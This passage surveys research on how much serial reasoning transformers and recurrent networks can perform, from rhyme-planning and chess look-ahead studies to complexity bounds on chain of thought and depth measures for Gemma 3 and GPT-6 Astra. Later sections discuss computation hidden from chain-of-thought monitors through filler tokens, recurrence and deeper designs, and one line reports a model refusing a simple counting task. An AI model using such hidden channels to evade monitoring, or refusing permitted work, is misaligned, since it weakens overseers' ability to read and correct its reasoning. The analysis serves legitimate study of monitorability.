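Lindsey and colleagues also reported what they call backward planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, in which a man saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

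When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the prediction for the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the other poems, or their tools may have missed the planning.

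It is fair to call this planning, since the model picks a goal several words ahead and then writes towards it, but the chain is short. In the forward pass at the line break, the sound of "grab it" activates features for the rhyme, and these activate candidate words. Those are two dependent steps, both leading towards the goal. Later passes use the stored goal when choosing each word. A regression would require the model to work out that "rabbit" needs "starving" before it, that "starving" needs "a" before it, and so on back to the start of the line. The experiment doesn't show this, since the goal could have the same effect by influencing each word directly, in one step.

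Small open models don't seem to plan rhymes at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and could steer them towards a rhyme only right before the rhyming word. When he activated a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. In another test, he replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He can't rule out a plan that his features don't capture, and says the result limits the scope of the earlier finding rather than refuting it.

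Model size appears to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe can predict the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the first word after it, and that this advantage grows in larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) could change the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by altering features at the end of the first line.

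Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of latent planning, however. It requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In a simple case, a model writes "an" instead of "a" because it is about to write "accountant". The model is then working back from a goal, but only by one step.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words in the second line of a couplet lead up to its rhyme. They steered a model towards a new rhyme, let it write the line and removed the last word. Then they gave the shortened couplet to the same model without steering. If the words had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it. Instead it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models don't do much backward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a similar test that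 also removes the first line, so that only the words of the second line can suggest its ending.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a more natural setting for regression, because the value of a move depends on the replies to it. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move on its own in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with one input position for each square of the board.

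In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the first three moves of the best line of play: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Changing the network's activity on the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

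Information about a later move thus influences an earlier one, as backward chaining requires. The line contains three moves, with two links between them. These experiments don't show that the network computes the links one after the other, since it could recognise a familiar three-move combination as a unit, as strong human players do.

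## What writing out the steps changes

A chain of thought is text that a model generates before its answer. The model takes each token back in as input at the bottom layer, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With T tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent results grows from about L layers to about (T + 1)·L.

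However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector it comes from contains thousands of numbers. Later positions can still attend to whatever else the network computed, but only in layers above the one that produced it.

### The eight-hop example, one token per hop

In the example with the chain from S to G, the network can write

> H T B M R D K S

and then answer yes. Each letter takes one hop. After writing T, the last position holds T, attends to the premise of "T follows from B" and writes B. This needs only two layers, one to mark each premise with its conclusion and one to retrieve it. A chain of a thousand hops needs a thousand written letters but no additional layers.

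A deeper network could make several hops in each pass and write down only the last. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with parity in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, training transformers on strings of up to 500 bits to write the running parity after every k-th bit. This worked as long as k was no more than about three.

### What each number of steps allows

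*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves to find the machine's current cell, then looks for the last token that records a symbol written in that cell.

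Attention computes averages, which makes this lookup awkward. If the machine is at cell 3, the average move is 3/10 after ten tokens but 3/20 after twenty, so the same cell gives different values. But the network can also compute 1/10 and 1/20, and the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, makes them identical. The construction needs a slightly more general form of this operation than real models use.

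Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper limits on what written steps let a transformer compute. If a transformer reads n tokens and writes t more, a program can simulate it in time roughly proportional to n² + t², because each token attends to all earlier ones. The program needs memory only for the written tokens and a few counters, since it can recompute everything else. The table combines these results with a later one about logarithmically many steps.

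| Written steps for a prompt of n tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | every finite-state machine, including the five cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time or more than linear memory |
| proportional to n² | also reachability along one-way edges |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P, including rules with several conditions |

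The result in the last row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Even these transformers cannot solve propositional planning unless P equals PSPACE. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of forward passes is probably impractical.

#### Why a few steps add nothing

Merrill and Sabharwal originally gave a bound of LOGSPACE for logarithmically many steps. Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0 for a particular number format, and Merrill and Sabharwal state the tighter bound in their work on log-depth transformers.

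Suppose the prompt has a million tokens and the network writes 20 more, each a 0 or a 1. There are about a million possible continuations. A circuit can contain a separate block for each one, and each block can check all 20 tokens at the same time, testing whether the network would write each token after those before it. Exactly one continuation passes, and the circuit outputs its last token. A larger vocabulary requires more blocks, but their number is still polynomial in the prompt length n.

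A wide, shallow circuit can try every possible 20-token text at once, even though writing the tokens lengthens the chain of dependent layers in the network. It can't do the same for 20 extra layers, because each layer updates the vectors at every position and there are far too many possible results to list. This is why a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to solve reachability, while the same number of written tokens is not, unless TC0 equals NL. Tracking five cups also takes more than logarithmically many tokens, unless TC0 equals NC1.

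#### Whether more steps always help

Once a chain of thought is at least linear in the input length n, making it slightly longer always makes more problems solvable. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves this without relying on any unproved conjecture. For example, ignoring constant factors, transformers can solve some problems by writing n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve by writing n.

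Le and colleagues start from a classical theorem that programs with substantially more time can solve more problems. Combined with Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations, it shows that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t. That gap is far too coarse, so they narrow it with a proof by contradiction. If n^1.01 steps were no better than n, they show by padding the input with meaningless symbols that n^1.02 steps would be no better than n^1.01. Repeating the argument would eventually make n⁹ steps no better than n, which contradicts the coarse result, so n^1.01 steps must solve some problems that n steps can't. The padding argument doesn't work for fewer than n steps, and the proof doesn't identify any familiar problem that needs the extra steps.

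### One gate per token

Li and colleagues use circuits instead of Turing machines. They prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values are its inputs, attention fetches those values, and the feedforward part computes the result.

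For example, to evaluate the circuit "x₂ and not x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network writes two tokens. The encoding at the second input specifies a NOT gate applied to the first input, so the network writes 1. The encoding at that new token specifies an AND of x₂ and the new token's value, so the network writes 1 again, which is the answer.

This needs only a constant number of bits per number and vectors whose length grows as log n. Without written steps, such a network can't even compute parity at every input length, so the benefit of writing them doesn't depend on a conjecture. But the construction is non-uniform, because the position encodings contain the circuit and have to change with the input length. With polynomially many written steps, the class of problems it can solve is therefore larger than P.

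The number of tokens in this construction matches the circuit's size, not its depth. A shallow circuit with a million gates would take a million tokens, even though most of its gates could run in parallel. Networks with wider vectors and log n bits of precision avoid some of this waste. Li and colleagues show that such a network with T written steps is exactly as powerful as a circuit with about T + 1 large gates, each of which can perform any TC0 computation. Each forward pass can therefore do a full round of parallel work, and the network has to write a step only to start another round.

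#### Separating depth from extra training signal

Training a network to write its steps also gives it more correct labels to learn from, so its results could improve even without any gain in serial depth. Li and colleagues controlled for this with a "hint" condition, in which the network had to output the same intermediate results at the input token positions but never read them back.

On permutations of five objects, shallow networks learned the task well only when they read the intermediate steps back. Without this, they mostly named the right object about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Reading the steps back also helped with repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating random circuits, most of all in shallow networks. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths. This is good evidence that reading the steps back matters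 in its own right. But the researchers wrote the correct steps themselves, and tested whether a network could predict each token given the correct ones before it.

### How short a chain of thought can be

The conditional results rule out only very short chains of thought. Amiri and colleagues prove much stronger bounds, without relying on conjectures, for transformers with hard attention, in which each head copies from a single position. To compute the parity of N bits, such a transformer must write a number of tokens proportional to N.

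Their proof first fixes some input bits so that they draw the attention heads away from the rest. Every vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with N. Fixing a few more bits for each written token therefore determines the whole text, including the answer. If the text grows more slowly than the input, most of the bits are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the network must be wrong on some inputs.

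A graph can encode a parity problem, so a similar bound holds for reachability. For a graph with E edges and V nodes, the network has to write on the order of E·log V tokens, about as many as it takes to list the edges in binary. Writing out a breadth-first search meets this bound.

These bounds don't carry over to ordinary attention, which can in principle compute parity by counting. But trained transformers struggle with parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to every bit affecting the answer, which forces the weights into a very narrow range that training rarely finds. They say it is an open problem whether a more realistic model allows much shorter chains of thought that a network can also learn.

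Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) get similar results in *Reasoning About Reasoning* by limiting how much information the network can use for each new token. If the text is split in two at any point, only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individually retrieved tokens can pass from the earlier part to the later one. Under this limit, deciding reachability in a graph with m edges takes at least on the order of m written tokens.

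Following k pointers takes only k tokens, however long the prompt is. The eight-hop example is this easier kind of problem because each step back from G has only one option, so eight letters are enough even if the prompt contains thousands of distracting rules.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested reachability on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, using graphs with up to 101 nodes. With hidden reasoning off, the model's accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew. With it on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The researchers then replaced the hidden reasoning with visible reasoning of a fixed length. Fifty or a hundred words helped only partly, but two hundred were enough even for the largest graphs, so GPT-5.2's own reasoning was longer than necessary. The linear growth in reasoning tokens is consistent with the theory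 but doesn't confirm it, since a model that searches a graph in the usual way would also show linear growth.

### Filler tokens

A model can also write tokens that carry no information, such as a row of dots. The next token is a dot whatever the upper layers compute, so none of their results are fed back into the first layer. Adding all the dots to the prompt in advance would give the same answer in a single forward pass. Eight dots in place of the eight letters would therefore give the network eight more positions but no more serial depth. Even with polynomially many filler tokens, a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0.

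The extra positions can still help with parallel work. In the eight-hop example, dots after the last rule would give a decoder the positions it needs to build the table of longer and longer jumps. Amiri and colleagues cite studies, including one by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in which filler tokens helped. They also note the worry that models could use such tokens for computation nobody can read.

They show that filler is a very poor substitute for written steps on parity. A hard-attention transformer would need the number of dots to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, whereas a linear number of informative tokens is enough. In their experiments with ordinary transformers, dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were far more dots than input bits. Li and colleagues mention an earlier test in which a language model prompted to write dots did no better than one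 that answered immediately, and they attribute this to the missing serial depth. But a model that wasn't trained to use filler might fail for that reason alone.

### Writing the way back first

Writing out the steps can make backward chaining visible. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* studies the same kind of tree problem as Brinkmann and colleagues, but its one-layer network writes out the path from the goal up to the root, then the same path in reverse.

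For the eight-hop example, its output would look like this:

> H T B M R D K S, then K D R M B T H G

When the network works forward from S, the rules alone don't determine whether K should lead to D or W. But the network has already written D just before K, so it can find the right branch in its own text.

The network's input represents each edge as one vector, with the parent in one half and the child in the other. To climb, one attention head compares the current node with the child halves and copies the matching edge. The parent half of that edge becomes the next current node. To write the path down as well, the network needs a second head, which tracks the phase and triggers the reversal when the root appears. The network can climb any number of edges this way because each one requires another written step rather than another layer.

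The paper proves that gradient descent finds weights that do this, and that these weights also work on trees not seen in training. This goes further than the results on expressive power, which show only that suitable weights exist. However, the training targets contain the whole path back, so the network learns how to carry out a backward chain but doesn't have to work out that it should start from the goal.

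The model is also simpler than a real transformer. It has no feedforward layers, and some of its weights are fixed in advance. It feeds each output vector back as input without converting it into a token, so the steps aren't written out as text. An observer can still read the path from the outputs because they are close to the vectors for the correct edges.

### What the theorems leave open

Most of the results above concern what a network could do with the right weights, not whether training finds those weights. Networks often learn steps quickly when researchers supply them, as did the large models Xu and colleagues trained on star graphs. A model that has to choose its own steps may choose badly. Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, with hidden reasoning off, to decide whether a string had more 1s than 0s by counting the 1s one at a time. It often refused, or skipped the counting and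 gave a wrong total.

Long texts also cause difficulties. In Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments, models too small to reliably handle long written searches solved very hard puzzles when they could occasionally write a summary and continue from it alone. In the corresponding theorem, the length of text the network has to handle at once depends on how much memory the algorithm needs, not on how long it runs.

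Another gap is that a model may not use the steps it writes. In the constructions, the answer depends on the written tokens by design, but an 80-layer network might solve the eight-hop example in one forward pass and write the eight letters without needing them. A longer chain wouldn't necessarily rule this out, because the network could merge its steps.

There is more reason to think the text matters when rules have several conditions. Unless TC0 equals P, a fixed-depth transformer that reliably solved such problems at every size would have to pass intermediate results through its tokens. But the tokens could encode those results in any form that later passes can use, even if a reader would interpret the text differently.

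Li and colleagues cite studies in which worked examples helped a model even though the reasoning steps in the examples were wrong. These results suggest that part of the benefit comes from the form of the examples, but they don't show that the model ignores the steps it writes itself.

Editing the text partway through tests this more directly. In the eight-hop example, we could stop the network after H, T, B and M, replace M with V, and let it continue. V follows from Z and Z follows from Y, so a network that relies on its text should write Z, then Y, and answer no. If it still answers yes, it either got the answer some other way or detected the error and went back to the rules.

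## What recurrence changes

Written steps lengthen a chain by returning each result to the bottom layer as a token. Recurrent networks can lengthen it without writing the result down. Mozer and colleagues warn that the two main kinds of recurrence are easy to confuse. Recurrence over depth runs the same layers several times on the same input before the network produces a token. Recurrence over tokens carries hidden activity from one position into the processing of the next.

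Suppose one pass through a block of layers makes one hop in the eight-hop example. With recurrence over depth, the network runs the block eight times at the last position, gets from G back to S, and then answers. With recurrence over tokens, it can make one hop for each word it writes, whatever the words are. After writing the eight words "Let me have a careful look at this", it has made all eight hops without showing any of them in the text.

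### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer has some initial layers, a block that it repeats, and some final layers. The string-reading network in Merrill and Sabharwal's work on log-depth transformers repeats a block of eight layers, then applies nine final ones. These 17 sets of weights act as 89 layers on a string of 1,000 symbols and as 169 layers on a string of a million. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the block's temporary values would otherwise still be there on its next run, so the block subtracts them after using them.

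*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows exactly what looping adds if the prompt also ends with polynomially many blank tokens. The table ignores constant factors. TC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits solve in depth proportional to log n.

| Loops for a prompt of n tokens | Loops for a million tokens | What the network can solve |
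|---|---|---|
| a fixed number | the same fixed number | exactly TC0 |
| log n | about 20 | exactly TC1, which includes the five cups, single pointers and one-way reachability |
| (log n)² | about 400 | the same as threshold circuits of depth (log n)² |
| any fixed power of log n | depends on the power | all of NC |

The proof first shows that a fixed-depth transformer with enough blank tokens can compute everything in TC0, including the simple translations that reduce one problem to another. With log n loops, the transformer can also decide reachability, which is complete for NL, so it can carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory. It uses such a translation to write out a description of the circuit it has to evaluate, then evaluates one level of that circuit per loop.

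Blank tokens also make a decoder less dependent on the order of the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a decoder can imitate any encoder with ℓ layers if n·ℓ blank tokens follow the prompt. Each group of n blank tokens computes one encoder layer and reads its input from the group before it. The decoder could therefore use the 13-layer encoder method for composing 64 functions, even with the query at the end.

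Numerical precision matters less than the number of loops. According to Svete and colleagues, looped transformers whose precision doesn't grow with n match circuits of the same depth that have AND and OR gates but no majority gates. Such circuits can decide reachability in depth proportional to log n, so a looped transformer doesn't need growing precision to decide it.

#### Why rules with several conditions remain hard

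Each loop can apply every rule whose conditions are already established. Suppose A, B and E are known, C follows from A and B, D from C and E, and G from C and D. The first loop establishes C, the second D and the third G. With n facts, n loops are enough, so a looped transformer can solve Horn entailment if the number of loops can grow as fast as the prompt's length.

Doing it in far fewer loops is difficult. For a sequence of 1,000 such dependent conclusions, this method takes 1,000 loops, while (log₂ 1,000)² is about 100. Horn entailment is P-complete, so a network that solved it with some fixed power of log n loops would put all of P inside NC. Unless the two classes are equal, looping loses most of its speed on these rules.

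### Carrying hidden activity to the next token

Looping an L-layer network k times gives it about kL layers, but information still flows in the same direction. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a state that depends on an earlier one still has to be in a higher layer, so more loops only delay when the network runs out of layers.

Recurrence over tokens avoids the problem by returning the state to a lower layer each time. The clearest example comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, who published their design in August 2026. An ordinary model discards the top layer's vector after choosing a token from it. Theirs combines that vector with the chosen token and uses the result as the next input:

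u_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

where h_{t−1} is the top layer's vector at the previous position and e_t is the embedding of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The token thus acts as a filter on a vector with thousands of components. This adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of producing a token.

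#### Training without going word by word

Each input now depends on the finished computation for the previous token, so exact training would have to process a text one token at a time, as in older recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues approximate the recurrence with a few passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, with all positions in parallel.
2. The second pass shifts every top-layer vector one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all the layers again, still in parallel.
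3. Any further pass does the same with the vectors from the pass before it.

With three passes, the network trains on two consecutive feedback steps. Of two schedules, the one that needed less computation used one pass for 75 per cent of training, two for 22 per cent and three for 3 per cent, and took 1.28 times the usual computation. A network trained with at most two passes became unstable when feedback continued for longer than in training, while one that used three passes for 3 per cent of training remained stable even after 1,000 feedback passes. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough.

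The models had a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best model scored 68.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the feedback switched off. With feedback and a second pass over the prompt, it scored 73.1 per cent. An ordinary model scored 68.4 per cent after training on the same amount of text and 70.1 per cent after a trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if it did part of the work internally instead of writing it out. The effect was weaker after tuning on solutions that spell out every step.

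#### How deep the hidden chain becomes

Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't make generation as a whole any deeper. An ordinary 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can already carry out a chain of about 64,000 dependent layers, but the chain has to pass through a written token every time it returns to the bottom layer. With feedback, the chain can return through the hidden vector instead. The part of the chain that a reader can't follow therefore grows with the length of the text, reaching about 64,000 layers in this example instead of about 64. The prompt doesn't add to it in the same way, because the model reads the prompt in one or two parallel passes.

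The trained model seems to use very little of the recurrence its design allows. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model's internal activity from the text alone, using four written solutions to mathematics problems that averaged 420 tokens. Three parallel passes reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2 per cent, and the most likely next token agreed at 99.88 per cent of positions. Running up to 32 passes hardly improved on four. If the model had been following a hidden chain for hundreds of tokens, three passes could not have recovered it. Apparently each state depended mainly on the text and the last few hidden vectors.

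That may be because training never directly rewarded the network for a chain longer than two feedback steps. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires sequential processing during training. Such parallel approximations make recurrent networks practical to train, but they may also make the networks less likely to learn the long chains that recurrence permits.

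#### Other routes from one token to the next

*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that feeds an upper layer's vector at one token into many layers at the next, partly through attention and partly through the residual stream. Training starts with one pass over the text, then recomputes every second position, and finally recomputes the positions in between, which can use the updated results. The design roughly doubles the computation for training but adds only 9 per cent to the time per generated token. Models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters predicted text better than ordinary transformers given the same training computation, and matched a transformer that loops three times. But better text prediction doesn't show that the networks follow longer chains.

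A state can also move sideways without returning to a lower layer. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) blends each layer's output at one token into the same layer at the next. A chain can then move to a higher layer or a later token, but never to a lower layer. In a 64-layer network that reads 1,000 tokens, it can take at most about 1,064 steps, compared with 64,000 when the top layer feeds the bottom one. Aviss reports 61 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but an oracle chose between one and four passes for each question, so this is an upper bound on what the network could score if it always chose well.

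### Recurrent layers that don't need to run in sequence

State-space models such as Mamba also pass a state from one token to the next within a layer. They look as though they should escape the depth limit, since the state after 1,000 tokens comes from 1,000 successive updates. But the updates are linear:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where h_t is the state, and A_t and b_t depend on the current input. Writing out a few steps gives

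h_t = b_t + A_t b_{t−1} + A_t A_{t−1} b_{t−2} + …

so the network needs only products of the A's and a sum. It doesn't have to finish one state before it starts work on the next.

In Mamba, each A_t is diagonal, so each component of the state has its own multiplier, independent of the other components. If one token multiplies a component by 0.9 and the next by 0.5, the combined effect is 0.45, in either order. Threshold circuits can multiply many numbers and then add the results in constant depth. Mozer and colleagues cite *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* for the conclusion that models of this type are no more expressive than ordinary transformers. A fixed number of such layers can't track the coin under five cups through arbitrarily many moves unless TC0 equals NC1.

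#### What a negative eigenvalue adds

Shuffling cups is harder because the order of the moves matters, and a diagonal matrix can't move anything from one place to another. A newer design called DeltaNet uses

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input, and β is a number. Take two cups and let k be (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, A replaces both entries of the state by their average, so the network loses track of the coin. With β = 2, it becomes

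A = (0 1; 1 0)

with the semicolon separating the rows, and this exchanges the two entries. In the direction of k, the matrix multiplies by 1 − β, which is −1 here. The original DeltaNet kept this multiplier, an eigenvalue of A, between 0 and 1. Extending the range to −1 lets a single layer swap any two of five cups with each token, for as many tokens as there are.

The layer's steps still don't have to run in sequence. Matrix multiplication is associative, so path merging works here too, and it gives the same answer as running the layer step by step, apart from rounding. Such a network can therefore train in parallel even though it can do more than a transformer of the same depth.

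*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a fixed number of ordinary attention and DeltaNet layers, with negative eigenvalues and polynomially many blank tokens, can solve every problem in NC1. It also shows that, apart from details of uniformity, these hybrids can solve exactly the problems in PNC1, a class that contains NC1 and lies inside LOGSPACE. Following single pointers is complete for LOGSPACE, so even these networks can't trace chains like the one from G to S at every length with a fixed number of layers, unless PNC1 equals LOGSPACE. A pointer chain has as many possible positions as there are facts, but the state of a DeltaNet layer has a fixed size.

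### Plans that grow square by square

Some recurrent networks do seem to build long chains literally. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must get boxes onto target squares and can push them but not pull them. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network, called DRC, in 2019. It has three recurrent layers and runs all three of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layer updates. Its state then carries over to the next move. It learned to choose moves through reinforcement learning, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

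Thomas Bush and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained linear probes to read the network's plans from its activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. When Bush and colleagues changed the activity that encoded these plans, the network's moves changed accordingly. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which the researchers compare to a parallel bidirectional search.

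Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in a network of this type with 1.29 million parameters. Some channels of its state represent a direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Learned filters extend this activity to the next square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which allows another path to develop.

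The backward half of this process is regression in the strict sense, because it starts at the goal and repeatedly adds the push that must come immediately before. The architecture makes it difficult to merge path segments. Its filters cover three squares by three, so each update can extend a path by about one square, or about nine squares per move. Unlike a transformer's attention, these filters can't fetch a distant segment in one layer. The network also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, but these don't record where anything is. Two paths that meet in the middle join, which can halve the number of updates but doesn't give the exponential reduction of repeated doubling.

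Extra time also helps, as one would expect if the chain is still growing. Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when it could run for several additional steps before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often walks in circles at the start of a level, despite a penalty for every move, and does so less when it gets extra steps to compute. It seems to have learned to walk in circles to get more sequential computation, which filler tokens can't provide in an ordinary transformer.

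### Measuring hidden depth

Layer counts are a poor way to compare networks that differ this much. A Mamba layer and an attention layer do different things, and a looped network may apply a few distinct layers many times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody knows how to find that minimum in general, so they calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down.

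A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a circuit depth of 9. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in pairs over two levels, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output needs one multiplication and two levels of addition, for a depth of 3. Longer vectors and longer prompts add only a few more levels of addition.

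For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the following bounds, where T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Layers | Bound on opaque serial depth | At maximum prompt length | Operations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 | about 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 | about 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 | about 182 |
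| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 | about 188 |

Retrieving information from another position takes up most of a layer's operations, since the network has to compare vectors and add up the results. A depth of 11,662 therefore doesn't mean 11,662 hops. At one hop per layer, the largest model has room for about sixty. The depth measure limits the number of serial steps, but it doesn't measure how many hops a merging method can complete in each step.

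Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to compute such bounds. Its results are about 28 per cent higher than the bounds they calculated by hand. It gives a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which activates a similar number of parameters. The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth, but part of the difference arises because their example has 28 layers and Gemma has 48.

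#### Which steps count as readable

The bound depends heavily on where we let a chain end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user and suggest, for example, testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate step alone. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research replaced this with a rule that users can apply before training, which they first published on the organisation's blog in September 2026. Under this rule, a step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, has no new symbols to use, and hasn't been modified to treat its output as another type of data.

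Under this rule, a model that reasons in ordinary tokens keeps the depth of one forward pass even if training makes its text garbled, while one that reasons in 1,000 invented tokens has the depth of 1,000 passes. An invented token carries no more information than an ordinary one, but a reader has no starting point for working out what it means. The measure therefore describes a model's design rather than how legible its reasoning is. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report it alongside direct tests of whether monitors can follow the text.

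For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the result is 6,880. Doubling the length of the vectors adds less than 5 per cent, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues know of no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000.

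The next table compares the designs by how many layers an unreadable chain can pass through while a network with L layers processes T tokens. It combines the two papers' estimates and leaves out the operations inside each layer.

| Design | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about L |
| All layers looped k times | about k·L |
| Mamba or DeltaNet | somewhat more than L, because merging T updates takes extra rounds |
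| Nonlinear recurrence within each layer | about L + T |
| Top layer feeds the bottom at every generated token | about L·T |
| Hidden activity stored in a memory that lasts between conversations | no limit in terms of L and T |

Transformers store keys and values for earlier tokens so that later ones can attend to them. In an ordinary looped network, each loop reads only what the same loop or an earlier one stored. A variant in which all loops share one store belongs near the bottom of this table, because the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop produced at the previous token, and depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues cite a September 2026 LessWrong post that warns about this design.

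### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's only confirmation about Astra's depth is Pachocki's statement that the model's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth rests on press reports, which Pachocki neither confirms nor denies in the statement as Sheffield and colleagues quote it.

The two claims are compatible. A network that runs 60 layers twice is as deep as one that runs 120 layers once, so a looped model can easily stay within the stated range. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers.

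Sheffield and colleagues raise another problem with the comparison. Depth hardly grew in open models after GPT-4, and OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If those models were two thirds as deep as GPT-4, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be three times as deep as they were. Sheffield and colleagues consider a twofold or threefold increase possible, and note that even a doubling equals years of growth at the usual rate.

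Sheffield and colleagues also say, citing OpenAI's system card for Astra, that monitors have much more difficulty following its chain of thought than that of earlier models. Greater depth could be one reason, because the model could do more computation between tokens. But they call the cause unclear, and a change in training alone could have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that differ in depth but had the same training.

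What Pachocki's statement rules out also depends on what the computation graph covers. If the graph includes everything between one readable token and the next, a factor of two rules out both a shared store across loops and feedback from the top layer, since either would make Astra hundreds of times deeper over a long answer. If the graph covers only the layers that run for a single token, a factor of two rules out neither. The broader reading seems more natural for a response to concerns about hidden reasoning, but the quoted words allow either.

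### What doubling the depth would do

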